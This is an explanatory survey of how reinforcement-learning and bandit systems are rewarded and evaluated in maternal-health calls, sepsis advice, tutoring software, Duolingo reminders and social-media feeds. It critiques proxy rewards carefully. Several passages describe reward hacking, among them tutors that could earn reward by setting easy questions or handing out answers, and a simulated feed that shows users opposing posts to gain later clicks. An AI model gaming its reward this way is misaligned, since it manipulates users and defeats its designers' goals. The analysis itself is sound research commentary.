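*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) reports that the main trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 participants, each taking part for 70 days. The researchers had first tried the bandit algorithm on ten people. Because it sends prompts partly at random, they can estimate how one prompt affects the next brushing session. But every participant had the app, so the trial cannot show how they would have brushed without it. Ten weeks of brushing times also cannot establish that anyone avoided tooth decay.

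### Which mothers receive a call

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends recorded health messages each week to pregnant women and new mothers, about 90% of whom live below the World Bank's international poverty line. Roughly 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can phone some of them to encourage them to keep listening, but there are far too few to call everyone. A system called SAHELI began choosing whom to call in April 2022. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, report that the system served more than 350,000 mothers.

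SAHELI uses a *restless bandit*, which takes later consequences into account, unlike an ordinary bandit. "Restless" means that a mother's state can change even in a week when nobody calls her. A mother counts as engaged in any week when she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The system receives a reward of 1 for each week she is engaged and 0 for each week she isn't. It uses past records to estimate how likely each mother is to become or stay engaged, with and without a call.

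It then gives each mother a priority score called the *Whittle index*. Suppose the system received a bonus for each mother it didn't call. A mother's index is the smallest bonus at which not calling her would be as good as calling her. Each week, health workers call the mothers with the highest scores.

In an invented example, a call raises one mother's chance of listening next week from 60% to 70%, and another's from 10% to 40%. The second mother is less likely to listen with or without the call, but the call raises her chance by more. The index extends this comparison to later weeks.

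ARMMAN and its partners tested the system in two randomised trials, one with 23,003 women over seven weeks and one with 9,000 over six weeks of calls. They measured lost engagement, which is the decline in listening since the start, added up over the weeks. The second trial compared two ways of training the system. The *two-stage* version first predicts each mother's responses as accurately as possible and then ranks the mothers. The *decision-focused* version trains the predictor to produce the ranking that leads to the most listening.

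| Trial | Method | Compared with | Reduction in lost engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Two-stage | No calls | 32% (p = 0.044) |
| First | Calling mothers in rotation | No calls | 5% (p = 0.74) |
| First | Two-stage | Calling in rotation | 28% (p = 0.098) |
| Second | Two-stage | No calls | 10% |
| Second | Decision-focused | No calls | 31% |

This is stronger evidence than a single-arm trial, because it includes a comparison with similar women who received no calls. The evidence for the algorithm itself is weaker. Its advantage over a simple rotation was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, though Verma and colleagues call it significant at 0.1. The two-stage version also did much better in the first trial than in the second.

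### From listening to health

For years, the programme measured its success by whether mothers listened to its calls. Earlier work had linked the messages to better knowledge and infant care, but *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (2024) points out that nobody had shown a connection between the system's choice of calls and what mothers did. In *Beyond Listenership*, Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) tried to show one in a trial with 34,453 women, followed by a telephone survey of some of them. The paper highlights three results from the first two of the trial's three enrolment groups.

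| Question | Control group | Women who took a call | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium pills after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Taking iron pills after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Baby's weight at birth | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

Dasgupta and colleagues describe all three improvements as statistically significant, but the iron result misses the usual threshold of p < 0.05. If the calls had no effect and the answers to the survey's 23 questions were independent, two or more questions would still show significant differences at that threshold about a third of the time. The third enrolment group showed no significant difference. The researchers attribute this to its higher listening rate, which left less room for improvement.

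The comparison may also overstate the benefit of the calls. The system selected 4,495 women in the treatment group, of whom 3,469 answered the health worker, and only those who answered could enter the survey comparison. The researchers matched them by Whittle index with control women whom the system would have selected. But some of those control women would not have answered a health worker, and women who answer such calls may also be more likely to take their pills. Every woman in the comparison answered the survey call, which removes some of this bias but probably not all. An earlier study had included women who missed the health worker's call, and its results were inconclusive. Dasgupta and colleagues treat their inclusion as a flaw, but including everyone the system selected is the usual way to preserve the benefit of randomisation.

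The question about the baby's weight is harder to interpret. The researchers treated it as a test of knowledge, but they scored "2.5" and "more than 2.5", presumably kilograms, as the correct answers. A mother who accurately reported a lighter baby would apparently have been marked wrong. When asked only whether they knew the weight, about 99% of mothers in both groups said yes.

The calcium result is encouraging, but it relies on women's own reports. It is still better evidence about health than HeartSteps or Oralytics can offer, because the researchers measured something beyond the reward. The survey does not address a gap in the reward. A mother who already listens every week gets a low score because a call would hardly change her listening, even if she has a difficult pregnancy and would benefit from talking to a health worker.

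### How doctors use sepsis advice

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues gave 24 intensive-care clinicians sepsis recommendations from the AI Clinician. The clinicians worked through real patients' cases and talked aloud as they decided.

Some clinicians ignored the advice throughout, and some accepted part of it in every case. Others accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. A fourth group "negotiated", following some parts and changing or delaying others. Explanations of the advice made the clinicians more confident but did not seem to change how often they agreed with it.

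A doctor who negotiates with the software, for example by accepting the recommended fluids but refusing the vasopressor, is following neither its policy nor their own usual practice. An estimate from past records of what would happen if doctors always followed the policy is therefore a poor guide to how that doctor's patients will fare. The 2023 study could not determine whether clinicians kept the good parts of the advice, because nobody knew the right treatment for each case.

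Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, addressed this with a different model and a panel of experts. For each patient, the model finds the 100 most similar moments in past records, groups them by the treatment doctors gave, and recommends the treatment with the lowest in-hospital death rate. It was not trained by RL, so the experiment is evidence about how doctors handle treatment advice, which an RL system could also produce, but not about the quality of RL advice.

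The researchers first scored the model on the records of 6,928 patients who were not in its training data. They used weighted importance sampling, the method also used to score the AI Clinician, with a reward based on survival and changes in organ failure. Overall, the model's advice scored 2.97 points above the doctors' decisions (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61), but this advantage disappeared in some types of complex cases.

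| Type of complex case | Advice minus doctors (95% interval) | Significantly worse than in other cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible treatments differ widely | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) | Yes |
| Abnormal results in many body systems | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) | Yes |
| Many plausible treatments | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) | No |
| High organ-failure score | 2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) | No |

All four intervals include zero, so the records do not establish that the advice was worse than the doctors' decisions in these cases. But they show that an overall average can hide a drop in quality where doctors are most likely to want help. Severity alone doesn't seem to explain the drop, since it did not appear for patients with high organ-failure scores.

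In late 2025, 228 American critical-care physicians each made decisions on four to six complex written cases based on real patients. A panel of five specialists had already rated every possible treatment, and a decision counted as optimal if it had the panel's top rating. Each physician saw one type of advice, except in one randomly chosen case, where the software withheld it.

| What physicians saw | Optimal decisions | Expected if they always followed the advice |
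|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The difference between 47.1% and 56.3% was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.077). A single recommendation did significantly better than a list of options to avoid. This surprised the researchers, who had expected less prescriptive advice to leave more room for a physician's own reasoning.

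### Filtering or reliance

The experiment may show that doctors filter out bad advice. Those who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by following it. When the advice was poor, they more often chose a neighbouring treatment, such as the recommended amount of fluid with a different vasopressor plan. These neighbouring choices were much more likely to be optimal than choices further away. When the advice was good, they chose neighbouring treatments less often than physicians without advice. Seven participants, five of whom had seen a single recommendation, wrote that the advice made them think harder or look at the case again.

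The gap between 56.3% and 31.8% mostly reflects doctors not following the advice. To judge whether the advice helped, we should compare 56.3% with 47.1%, and that gain could be due to chance.

The other interpretation is that doctors relied on the advice without noticing when it was poor. Doctors chose the recommended treatment in 8.0% of decisions when they could not see the recommendation and 26.8% when they could. Sivaraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the increases for good and poor advice. Lists of options to consider had a similar effect. When a list of options to avoid gave poor advice, doctors became less likely to choose the treatments on it, even though some of them were good.

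Physicians probably adjusted the software's poor recommendations sensibly in many cases, but also copied some that they should have rejected. The evidence that the advice changed their choices is stronger than the evidence that it improved them. The finding that physicians adjusted selectively depends on only six cases, so it may partly reflect how the best treatments in those cases happened to compare with the software's suggestions.

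The setting limits both readings. Physicians took a median of 106 seconds per case, with no patient in front of them, and most were academics who had agreed to take part in a study about AI. A physician at the end of a night shift might check the advice less carefully, or might ignore it because of what they found when examining the patient. The panel's ratings also measure agreement with five specialists, which is only a proxy for patient survival.

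### The AI Clinician at the bedside

The AI Clinician's developers planned to move in stages towards using it with real patients. A registry entry for Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* describes an earlier study, XP1, in which the software ran in "shadow mode". Off-duty intensive-care doctors reviewed its recommendations using batches of patient data with identities concealed, so the researchers could check its safety without affecting anyone's treatment. The entry gives no results for XP1.

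In XP2, the software is to run in real time on bedside computers in four intensive-care units across two NHS trusts. The entry lists the study as "Not yet enrolling", with an estimated 64 participants. Patients must have early sepsis, be eligible for full treatment and have a good chance of surviving the first 24 hours, so the study leaves out some of the patients closest to death.

XP2 is an observational study of whether the system can work in a busy unit. Imperial College London plans a later randomised trial at many hospitals to test whether the system improves patients' outcomes.

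## Trials in education

The health trials mostly measured the behaviour their software was rewarded for, because health itself changes slowly. Education researchers can measure what pupils learn more easily, by testing them before and after a lesson and comparing those taught by a learned policy with those taught another way. But designers often reward the software for something they can measure sooner than the result of a final test.

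### Choosing a reward for teaching

The reward that can be measured soonest is whether a student answers the next question correctly. This works for a program that chooses only the hints, as in an example from *Statistical Consequences of using Multiarmed Bandits to Conduct Adaptive Educational Experiments* (Rafferty, Ying and Williams, 2019), where the program chooses between text and video. A program that also chooses the questions can earn the reward by giving easy ones.

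*Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) sets out a reward that counters this. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a right answer earns more the harder the question was:

expected reward = (difficulty − difficulty of the easiest question) × chance of a right answer

The chance of a correct answer is calculated with the Rasch model, a standard formula in testing that uses only the gap between the pupil's proficiency and the question's difficulty. The figures below are for an invented pupil whose proficiency is 2 points above the difficulty of the easiest question.

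| Difficulty above the easiest question | Chance of a right answer | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.73 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 27% | 0.81 |

A program rewarded only for right answers would choose the first row, while this one chooses the third. But the formula treats pupils unequally. For a strong pupil, whose proficiency is 5 points above the easiest question's difficulty, the best choice under the formula is a question the pupil gets right about three times in four. For a weak pupil, whose proficiency only equals the easiest question's difficulty, it is one the pupil gets right just over one time in five. The paper describes the reward as a way to keep pupils at the edge of what they can do, and says it does not directly measure learning.

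The gain from a pre-test to a post-test is closer to what teachers want. It can still rise without lasting learning if the lesson drills the test questions, or if pupils forget the material a week later. *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* (2026) applies the idea to each interaction, rewarding a tutor for the immediate learning gain. Designers who add up these gains also have to subtract what pupils forget, or the tutor will be rewarded three times for teaching a pupil the same fact three times.

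Time is an ambiguous measure because designers can reasonably want pupils to spend more of it or less. The review *Where's the Reward?* (Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill, 2019) describes a tutor trained to minimise the time pupils spent on each problem. The tutor succeeded, but the review points out that a policy can reduce time by choosing problems that are quick to finish, whether or not pupils learn much from them.

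The language-learning app Duolingo has had the opposite trouble. Its staff need a measure of learning for their daily A/B tests, in which random groups of users get different versions of the app, and proper studies of learning take too long. In Duolingo's *Time Spent Learning Well*, the company describes three attempts. It first counted completed sessions, but somebody with 15 minutes a day can finish five easy sessions or three hard ones, so the count favoured people who kept repeating short, easy material. It then counted total learning time, which mostly reflected a small group of very studious users. The current measure is:

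minutes on lessons that advance the course + 0.5 × minutes on other lessons

Users also found ways to inflate their points. When a monthly challenge depended on points, users could collect them in bulk in the last few days, so Duolingo tied the challenge to a range of daily tasks instead. It also raised the points for lessons that advance the course, and reports that this added about 1.8 million minutes a day. The change clearly affected what people did in the app, but the reported result measures only time. Staff use these measures to make decisions about features, an example of what Gilbert and colleagues call human-driven RL.

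### Forty-one comparisons with other ways of teaching

Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill collected controlled experiments in which real students learned from a sequence of activities chosen either by RL or by another method (the baseline). They followed citations up to December 2018 and found 41 such studies, although the counts in their published categories add up to 40.

| Result | Studies |
|---|---|
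| RL beat every baseline | 21 |
| RL helped lower-performing students, with no significant difference overall | 4 |
| RL beat some baselines but not all | 4 |
| No significant difference | 10 |
| A baseline beat RL | 1 |

This is a better record than RL has in sepsis, and it comes from experiments with real students. But a study counted as a success if RL did better on any one outcome, usually a post-test score or the time taken to master the material. Many of the successful studies also used weak baselines. Of the studies that found a benefit for all or some students, 71% had compared RL only with a random order or with other RL policies not known to work well, compared with 35% of the studies that found no significant effect. A random order can be a fair baseline in some tasks, for instance because it happens to spread out the repetitions of a word, but few teachers would use one for a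 mathematics course.

The benefit of RL depended heavily on the material being sequenced. RL outperformed the baseline in 11 of 14 studies of flashcard-style learning, such as foreign vocabulary. Each word can be treated separately, and psychologists have long known that people remember words better when repetitions are spaced out. Policies based on models of forgetting did well, while two of the studies that found no difference used a model that assumed students never forget. In the one study where RL did worse, the baseline was also an adaptive program, built on a more detailed psychological theory but with no settings learned from data.

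No study found that RL beat every baseline when the software had to order topics that build on one another, as in school mathematics. Ordering such topics requires estimating how each one affects the next, which may take far more data than one experiment provides. Results were better when the topic was fixed and the software chose only the type of activity, such as whether to show a worked example or set a problem. Of the ten studies of this kind, four found an overall benefit and another four found a benefit for lower-performing students.

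Reinforcement learning succeeded less often in classrooms than in laboratories. Only 3 of 15 classroom studies found a significant overall benefit, and 4 more found one for lower-performing students. People in laboratory studies are often new to the material and learn it only from the software, whereas schoolchildren also have a teacher. Several of the unsuccessful policies, including one of the reviewers' own, had performed well beforehand in simulations that used only one student model.

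The reviewers conclude that RL works best when designers limit its choices and build in what psychologists already know about learning. The review contains little evidence of harm, since only one policy did significantly worse than its baseline. An ineffective tutor can still take up time that pupils could have spent on something better, but these studies mostly compared one use of that time with another.

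### A guide for lower-performing pupils

*Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (Ruan, Nie and colleagues, 2023) describes a later trial, in which RL chose how a tutor responded to pupils. Children in grades 3 to 5 followed an online story and had to find out whether a boat could carry a box of chocolates. They measured the box, calculated how many chocolates fit inside, and worked out the weight. When a child wrote to an on-screen guide, the RL policy chose a direct hint, a prompt towards the right idea, general encouragement or a smiley.

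The policy sees eight features, including the child's grade, pre-test score, mathematics anxiety and failed attempts. Its reward for each child is:

gain on the test − 0.013 × hints given + 0.1 × replies marked helpful − 8 if the child quits

The reward is weighted mainly toward gains in test scores. It would take about 77 hints to cancel the reward for one newly correct answer, though ten clicks on the "helpful" button add as much as one such answer. Rewarding approval can encourage flattery, but the guide could only send messages that educators and designers had written in advance.

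A less obvious flaw is that the test gain counts each of the eight questions that a child got wrong before and right afterwards, but subtracts nothing for questions that went from right to wrong. Suppose a child learns nothing between the tests and has a one-in-two chance of answering each question correctly in both. The child's total score doesn't change on average, but the expected gain in the reward is 2 points. Since this bonus arises under any policy, it mostly adds noise, which makes a small real improvement harder for the algorithm to detect.

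In the first study, the policy kept learning as children used it and was still changing after 28 updates. Ruan and colleagues then trained a fixed policy to imitate the average behaviour of the changing one, and tested it on a new group of children from areas with lower household incomes. Children in the control groups did the same mathematics without the story, the guide or any hints.

| | Study 1: guide | Study 1: control | Study 2: guide | Study 2: control |
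|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children analysed | 258 | 68 | 17 | 18 |
| Mean score before, out of 8 | 4.87 | 5.46 | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Mean improvement | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.70 | −0.22 |

Neither difference in improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.2 and p = 0.28). The title of the paper refers to children who scored 0 to 2 on the pre-test. With the guide, these children gained about 2 points in the first study and 2.3 in the second, more than the control group in both studies. The difference in the second study had a p-value of 0.013, but only seven of the children with the guide were in this low-scoring group. Ruan and colleagues report that the result is not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Two studies with three score groups each make six comparisons, and the simplest correction multiplies the p-value by six, to about 0.08.

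The pattern is plausible, since it appeared twice and four earlier studies in the 2019 review also found that RL mainly helped lower-performing students. But the trial does not show how much of the gain came from RL, because the children with the guide also had a story, hints and company, and spent longer on the task. Ruan and colleagues argue that the story alone is unlikely to explain the result, because an earlier study found no benefit from a similar story with ordinary hints. A control group whose guide chose its replies at random would have isolated the effect of RL.

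The researchers also examined what the fixed policy had learned. It was more likely to give direct hints to children with high pre-test scores and guided prompts to anxious children with low scores. The researchers suggest that beginners may need to work through more of the problem themselves. A policy rewarded only when the task was finished might well have given those children the answer.

Other trials have combined several outcomes into one judgement. *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* reports that an RL scheduler for online courses did well against two baselines when judged on learning gains, number of assignments and dropout together. A combined judgement is useful to a course provider, but a scheduler could make up for smaller learning gains by setting less work or keeping more people enrolled.

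### Duolingo's reminders

Duolingo has also used a bandit at a much larger scale, to choose the wording of its daily practice reminders. *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications* (Yancey and Settles, 2020) reports that it raised daily active users by 0.5% and the retention of new users by 2%, compared with a strong baseline. According to Duolingo's *Hi, it's Duo* (2020), this meant that tens of thousands of new learners returned to their lessons.

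Duolingo's "sleeping, recovering" bandit algorithm chooses which reminder to send a learner, and its reward is a completed lesson. The research team's published data cover about 200 million reminders and record whether each user responded within two hours. A reminder is most persuasive the first time a learner sees it and becomes less so with repetition, so an ordinary bandit would have failed because it would keep sending the reminder with the best response rate. The designers therefore lowered the score of any reminder a learner had seen recently and let the score recover over time, using the same forgetting curve with which Duolingo models how people remember words. "Recovering" refers to this change in score, and "sleeping" refers to options that are sometimes unavailable, such as a reminder that makes sense only on a Monday.

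The designers also had to correct for confounding. A reminder to keep up a long streak of daily practice goes to people who already have such a streak, and most of them would have done a lesson anyway, so its raw success rate would be high even if it had no effect. The designers therefore compared each reminder only with others sent to the same type of learner.

A reward measured over two hours, like the 30-minute step count in HeartSteps, could favour reminders that only changed what time of day people practised. The rise in daily active users is good evidence against this, because someone who practises at three o'clock instead of nine is still counted once that day.

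Neither result measures learning. A five-minute review of familiar words and a hard lesson on the past tense both count as a completed lesson, and the trial did not test whether the extra users knew more of the language. Regular practice probably helps most of them, so lesson completion is a sensible proxy for choosing between reminders, but it would be a poor one for choosing lessons because it would tend to favor the shortest and easiest. The reward also leaves out how reminders make people feel when they ignore them. In its account of the bandit, Duolingo jokes that most of us have swiped one away and "probably felt a bit guilty".

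### Who gets the worse lesson

A conventional experiment comparing two lessons assigns half the students to the worse one until it ends. A bandit algorithm can reduce this share by assigning later students to the lesson that seems to be working better. *Challenges in Statistical Analysis of Data Collected by a Bandit Algorithm* (Williams, Nogas and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments of this kind in three university classes. The approach is attractive because it benefits participants, though perhaps not all of them.

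Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of students learn better from a video and 20% learn better from a text.

| | Share who pass after the video | Share who pass after the text |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (80% of students) | 70% | 50% |
| Minority (20% of students) | 40% | 60% |
| All students | 64% | 52% |

A bandit that uses only the last row will soon assign nearly every student to the video. The overall pass rate rises from 58% under an even split to 64%. But the minority's pass rate falls from 50% to 40%, because almost none of them now get the text, compared with half in a conventional experiment. The bandit also stops collecting the evidence that would reveal the problem, since few students of either kind get the text.

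One remedy is a *contextual bandit*, which uses students' characteristics and can learn a different choice for each group. *Balancing Student Success and Inferring Personalized Effects in Dynamic Experiments* finds that contextual bandits improve outcomes for every subgroup in simulations. They can do this only if the data include the relevant characteristic. Small groups also supply less data, so the algorithm may take longer to learn what suits them.

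Bandits also make real differences between lessons harder to detect, because they split students unevenly. If a bandit sends 180 students to one lesson and 20 to the other, the comparison is only about as precise as one with 36 students in each. Rafferty and colleagues ran simulations based partly on data from ten earlier educational experiments. They found that researchers using bandits needed at least twice as many participants than an even split would require to have an acceptable chance of detecting a real difference. Starting the algorithm with optimistic assumptions about every lesson reduced the problem somewhat, because it then tried each lesson more often before dropping it.

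Bandits may still be ethically defensible. Rafferty and colleagues also found that fewer students got the worse lesson in a longer bandit experiment than under the usual practice, which is to run a shorter experiment and then choose one lesson for everybody else.

Bandit trials also more often show a difference that does not exist, especially when weaker students start the work before stronger ones. Suppose two lessons are equally good. The first 100 students are weak, split evenly between the lessons, and 30% of them pass. By chance, the algorithm then sends 80 of the next 100 students to lesson A. These students are strong, and 70% of them pass. Lesson A ends with 71 passes out of 130, or 55%, and lesson B with 29 out of 70, or 41%. Lesson A looks better only because a larger share of its students were strong, and the algorithm responds by sending it even more students. If the strong students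 come first, the same chance shift towards A makes A look worse, so the algorithm tends to correct itself.

Students choose when to start homework and online courses, so a school could end up using a lesson for years because of the order in which one class did its homework.

### Practice with a chatbot

Practice scores have become a much less reliable sign of learning now that pupils can ask a chatbot for the answer. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) tested this with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics pupils in Turkey, who practised in one of three ways and then took an exam without help. One group had only their usual books and notes. Another had GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to the language model GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was instructed, with teachers' input, to give hints and hold back the answer.

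| Practice with | Practice score compared with books and notes | Exam score compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

The guarded version removed most of the harm but did not raise exam scores, even though it greatly improved practice scores. A school that ranked the three options by practice scores would have placed GPT Base above books and notes, although students who used GPT Base scored lowest on the exam.

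The experiment shows that practice scores are a poor proxy for learning. Nobody had trained either chatbot to raise these pupils' practice scores, so the experiment does not show that RL caused the loss. But it suggests that an RL tutor rewarded for raising practice scores could learn to supply answers, since that is an easy way to raise them.

### Training language models to teach

Developers can stop a chatbot from giving answers away with instructions like those for GPT Tutor, or by training it with a reward it cannot earn just by giving answers. *The Assistance Dilemma* uses a simulated student's gains on related problems as the reward. Suppose a student who is given the answer always finishes the current problem but then solves only 30% of related ones, while a student who is given a hint finishes the current problem 60% of the time and then solves 50% of related ones. A reward for finishing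 the current problem favours giving the answer, while a reward for solving related problems favours the hint.

This moves the reward much closer to learning, but the figure for related problems now depends on the simulated student. A language model playing that student may already know the method, so a hint may only prompt it to use what it knows. The same hint might not help a child who has never seen the method. The tutor would then have learned to remind instead of teach, and the reward would not distinguish the two. A trial could detect the difference by testing real pupils later without the tutor.

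RL can also control when students may use a chatbot, without changing the chatbot. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026) sets out a reward with a large bonus when the student completes the task and a small penalty for each time step before that. On their own, these two terms would favour early access whenever the chatbot speeds up the work. With an invented bonus of 100 and a penalty of 0.1 every five seconds, the system would earn 88 if a student finished in 10 minutes with the chatbot and 70 if the student took 25 minutes without it.

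The designers therefore add terms based on theories of learning. One such theory is *productive failure*, the idea that pupils learn more from an explanation if they have first struggled with the problem. In the invented example, the system would hold the chatbot back only if the added terms favoured waiting by more than 18 points. Somebody has to choose the weights of these terms, much as the designers of Oralytics had to choose a penalty for each prompt, and the time a pupil takes to finish is little help in choosing them.

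## What company documents and court cases show about social media

Social media companies publish less than the designers of tutors and health apps, who usually disclose the reward they chose. Most of what outsiders know about social media feeds therefore comes from engineering papers, leaked memos and lawsuits. The engineering papers show that some platforms use RL, often for one part of a larger system.

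### RL at YouTube and Facebook

YouTube recommends videos in two stages. Programs called candidate generators each pick promising videos from a catalogue of millions, and a separate model then ranks them for the home page or the panel beside a video. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) described a candidate generator trained by RL. Its reward reflects "different user activities" and is zero for a video the user doesn't click. The system adds up rewards over 4 to 10 hours, so a video gets credit for what the user watches later that day, but not for whether the user is glad a week later to have watched it.

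The generator learns mainly from the logs of older recommenders, so it can learn their mistakes. In a simulation with ten videos, video 1 is worth 1 point, video 2 is worth 2, and so on, but the old recommender showed the lowest-scoring videos most often. Without a correction, the new system chooses each video in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old one showed it. As a result, it chooses videos 5 and 6 most often and averages 5.5 points, although always choosing video 10 would earn 10. To remove this bias, the engineers give more weight to videos the old recommender rarely showed, much as importance sampling reweights patients in the sepsis studies.

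On the live site, this correction did not significantly change viewing time, but people watched 0.53% more videos. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that users were "getting more enjoyment". Their next version, which accounted for YouTube showing many videos at once, raised viewing time by 0.85% and lowered the number of videos watched by 0.16%. They counted this as an improvement too, but neither viewing time nor the number of videos watched shows whether people watched out of enjoyment or habit.

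The 0.85% gain also comes from comparing two RL versions with the same reward, so it doesn't measure what RL adds to a feed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that each version became the baseline for the next test, so the gains cannot be added together.

A second YouTube experiment isolates the horizon better. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, started from the home page's existing ranking model, which combined several predictions, including how much immediate engagement each video would bring. They replaced that one prediction with an estimate of long-term engagement:

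long-term value of a video = engagement now + expected long-term value of the next page of recommendations

As an invented example, suppose one video brings 12 minutes of viewing now and 5 later, while another brings 8 now and 15 later. The old model ranks the first video higher, but the new one ranks the second higher, by 23 total minutes to 17.

The two models had the same structure and inputs, so the comparison was fair. Over three weeks, users who got the long-term version had more engagement per session. Ie and colleagues show the increase only in a chart and describe the horizon only as "N days". In their simulations, the long-term versions also recommended higher-quality items, but better items led to longer sessions in those simulations. The live test does not show whether real users got better videos or just spent more time on the site.

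Facebook used RL to decide which notifications to send to people's phones. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) explains that the company had previously scored each notification with supervised predictions, such as the chance of a click. That method can favour people who would have opened Facebook anyway. The RL system instead estimates the long-term value of sending a notification and of dropping it, and sends it if sending is better by a large enough margin. SAHELI similarly picks mothers to call by how much a call would change their listening.

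The reward for Facebook's notification system counted interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification sent. Gauci and colleagues do not say how far ahead the system looked when estimating rewards, though a similar one for people who manage Facebook pages learned from several weeks of data. The system experimented with its decisions and retrained every day on the results. Gauci and colleagues report a significant increase in activity and "meaningful interactions" but give no figure. The increase probably did not come from sending more notifications, because a controller kept the share sent close to the old level.

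All three are properly called RL systems because they learn from logged results and take later consequences into account. The candidate generator and the notification system also explore.

### Newer systems

Four papers from 2025 report live tests, the first three on feeds run by the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou. *OneRec Technical Report* describes a model that generates recommendations directly, and a version that uses a reward model (a program trained to score outputs) to choose among them. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* adds RL based on users' actual responses. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* applies RL to the relationship between each viewer and each video maker, first on a live-streaming service and then on Kuaishou's short-video feed. *RecoMind* describes a system that plans recommendations over a single session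 on a video platform.

| System | Compared with | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| OneRec with a reward model | Kuaishou's earlier system | Time in the app +0.54% (main app) and +1.24% (Lite app) |
| OneRec-V2 | First OneRec | Time in the app +0.47% and +0.74% |
| Viewer and video-maker pairs, live streams | Users without the new system | Revenue +38.64% |
| Viewer and video-maker pairs, short videos | Users without the new system | Average watch time +0.13% |
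| RecoMind | A policy that looks one step ahead | Watches of at least 10 seconds +15.81% |

The percentage gains in time spent in the app are small, but the first OneRec test covered feeds with 400 million daily users. If that many people each spent an hour a day in an app, a 0.54% gain would add about 19 seconds a day per person, or more than two million hours a day in total.

Not all of these tests isolate RL. OneRec-V2 also has a different architecture from its predecessor, so RL may account for only part of its advantage. But the choice of reward clearly matters. Training on the reward model mainly increased interactions such as likes, while training on users' own responses mainly increased time in the app. The OneRec-V2 report calls time in the app "the most important metric" and treats other metrics as reference values for user experience. The RecoMind paper describes its results as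 gains in satisfaction, but a "long watch" in its test lasts only ten seconds.

*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the YouTube method by reweighting several successive choices instead of one, to raise the total reward from a session.

### Engineers as part of the learning system

Gilbert and colleagues, who knew of Google's RL papers, wrote in 2022 that Twitter, YouTube, Facebook and Snapchat matched content to users with supervised learning. Both their account and Google's papers can be right, because a company can use RL in one component and leave most of the feed to supervised predictions. Gilbert and colleagues give practical reasons for relying on supervised learning. A video site has millions of possible actions, people's behaviour depends on things a website cannot measure, and companies can retrain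 large models at most once a day.

In a supervised feed, the software predicts how likely a user is to click, comment or share, and engineers decide how to rank posts using those predictions. Engineers can pursue long-term goals by choosing what to predict, even if the software does no planning. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes how Pinterest, a site for saving and sharing images, trained its recommendations on whether people came back to content. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, the number of active users rose by about 0.1%. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a system trained on users' answers to satisfaction questions. Satisfaction and watch time both rose in its live test, so the two goals did not conflict over the range the developers tried.

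Gilbert and colleagues call this process "human-driven RL". Engineers try a change on some users, keep it if the company's chosen metric rises relative to a control group, and then start again. In RL terms, the change is the action, the metric is the reward and the experiment is the exploration.

The comparison explains how a feed can drift towards a bad outcome even if no component of it plans ahead. Suppose a team launches 20 changes in a year, each of which raises engagement by 0.3% and lowers users' satisfaction by 0.2%. If the tests can detect only the effect on engagement, every launch will look like a success, but engagement will end the year about 6% higher and satisfaction about 4% lower without anyone having chosen that trade. If the experiments run long enough, the process as a whole also selects changes for their long-term effects, even when the ranking model predicts only the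 next click.

But engineers usually choose one formula for millions of people, while an RL system can learn a different sequence of posts for each user. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated feed did this when it showed left-wing users right-wing posts to get more clicks later. That strategy loses clicks at first, and a ranker that predicts only immediate responses would not account for the later gain. Engineers could choose a formula with a similar average effect, but they would find it much more slowly.

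The comparison also leaves out that engineers can notice harms the metric doesn't measure and change the metric. Gilbert and colleagues accept that this oversight can reduce reward hacking. How well it works depends on whether managers will accept a lower score on the metric, a choice that managers at Facebook faced.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the news feed would prioritize posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", especially among friends and family. He presented the change as good for users' well-being and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Journalists later learned how the change worked from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied.

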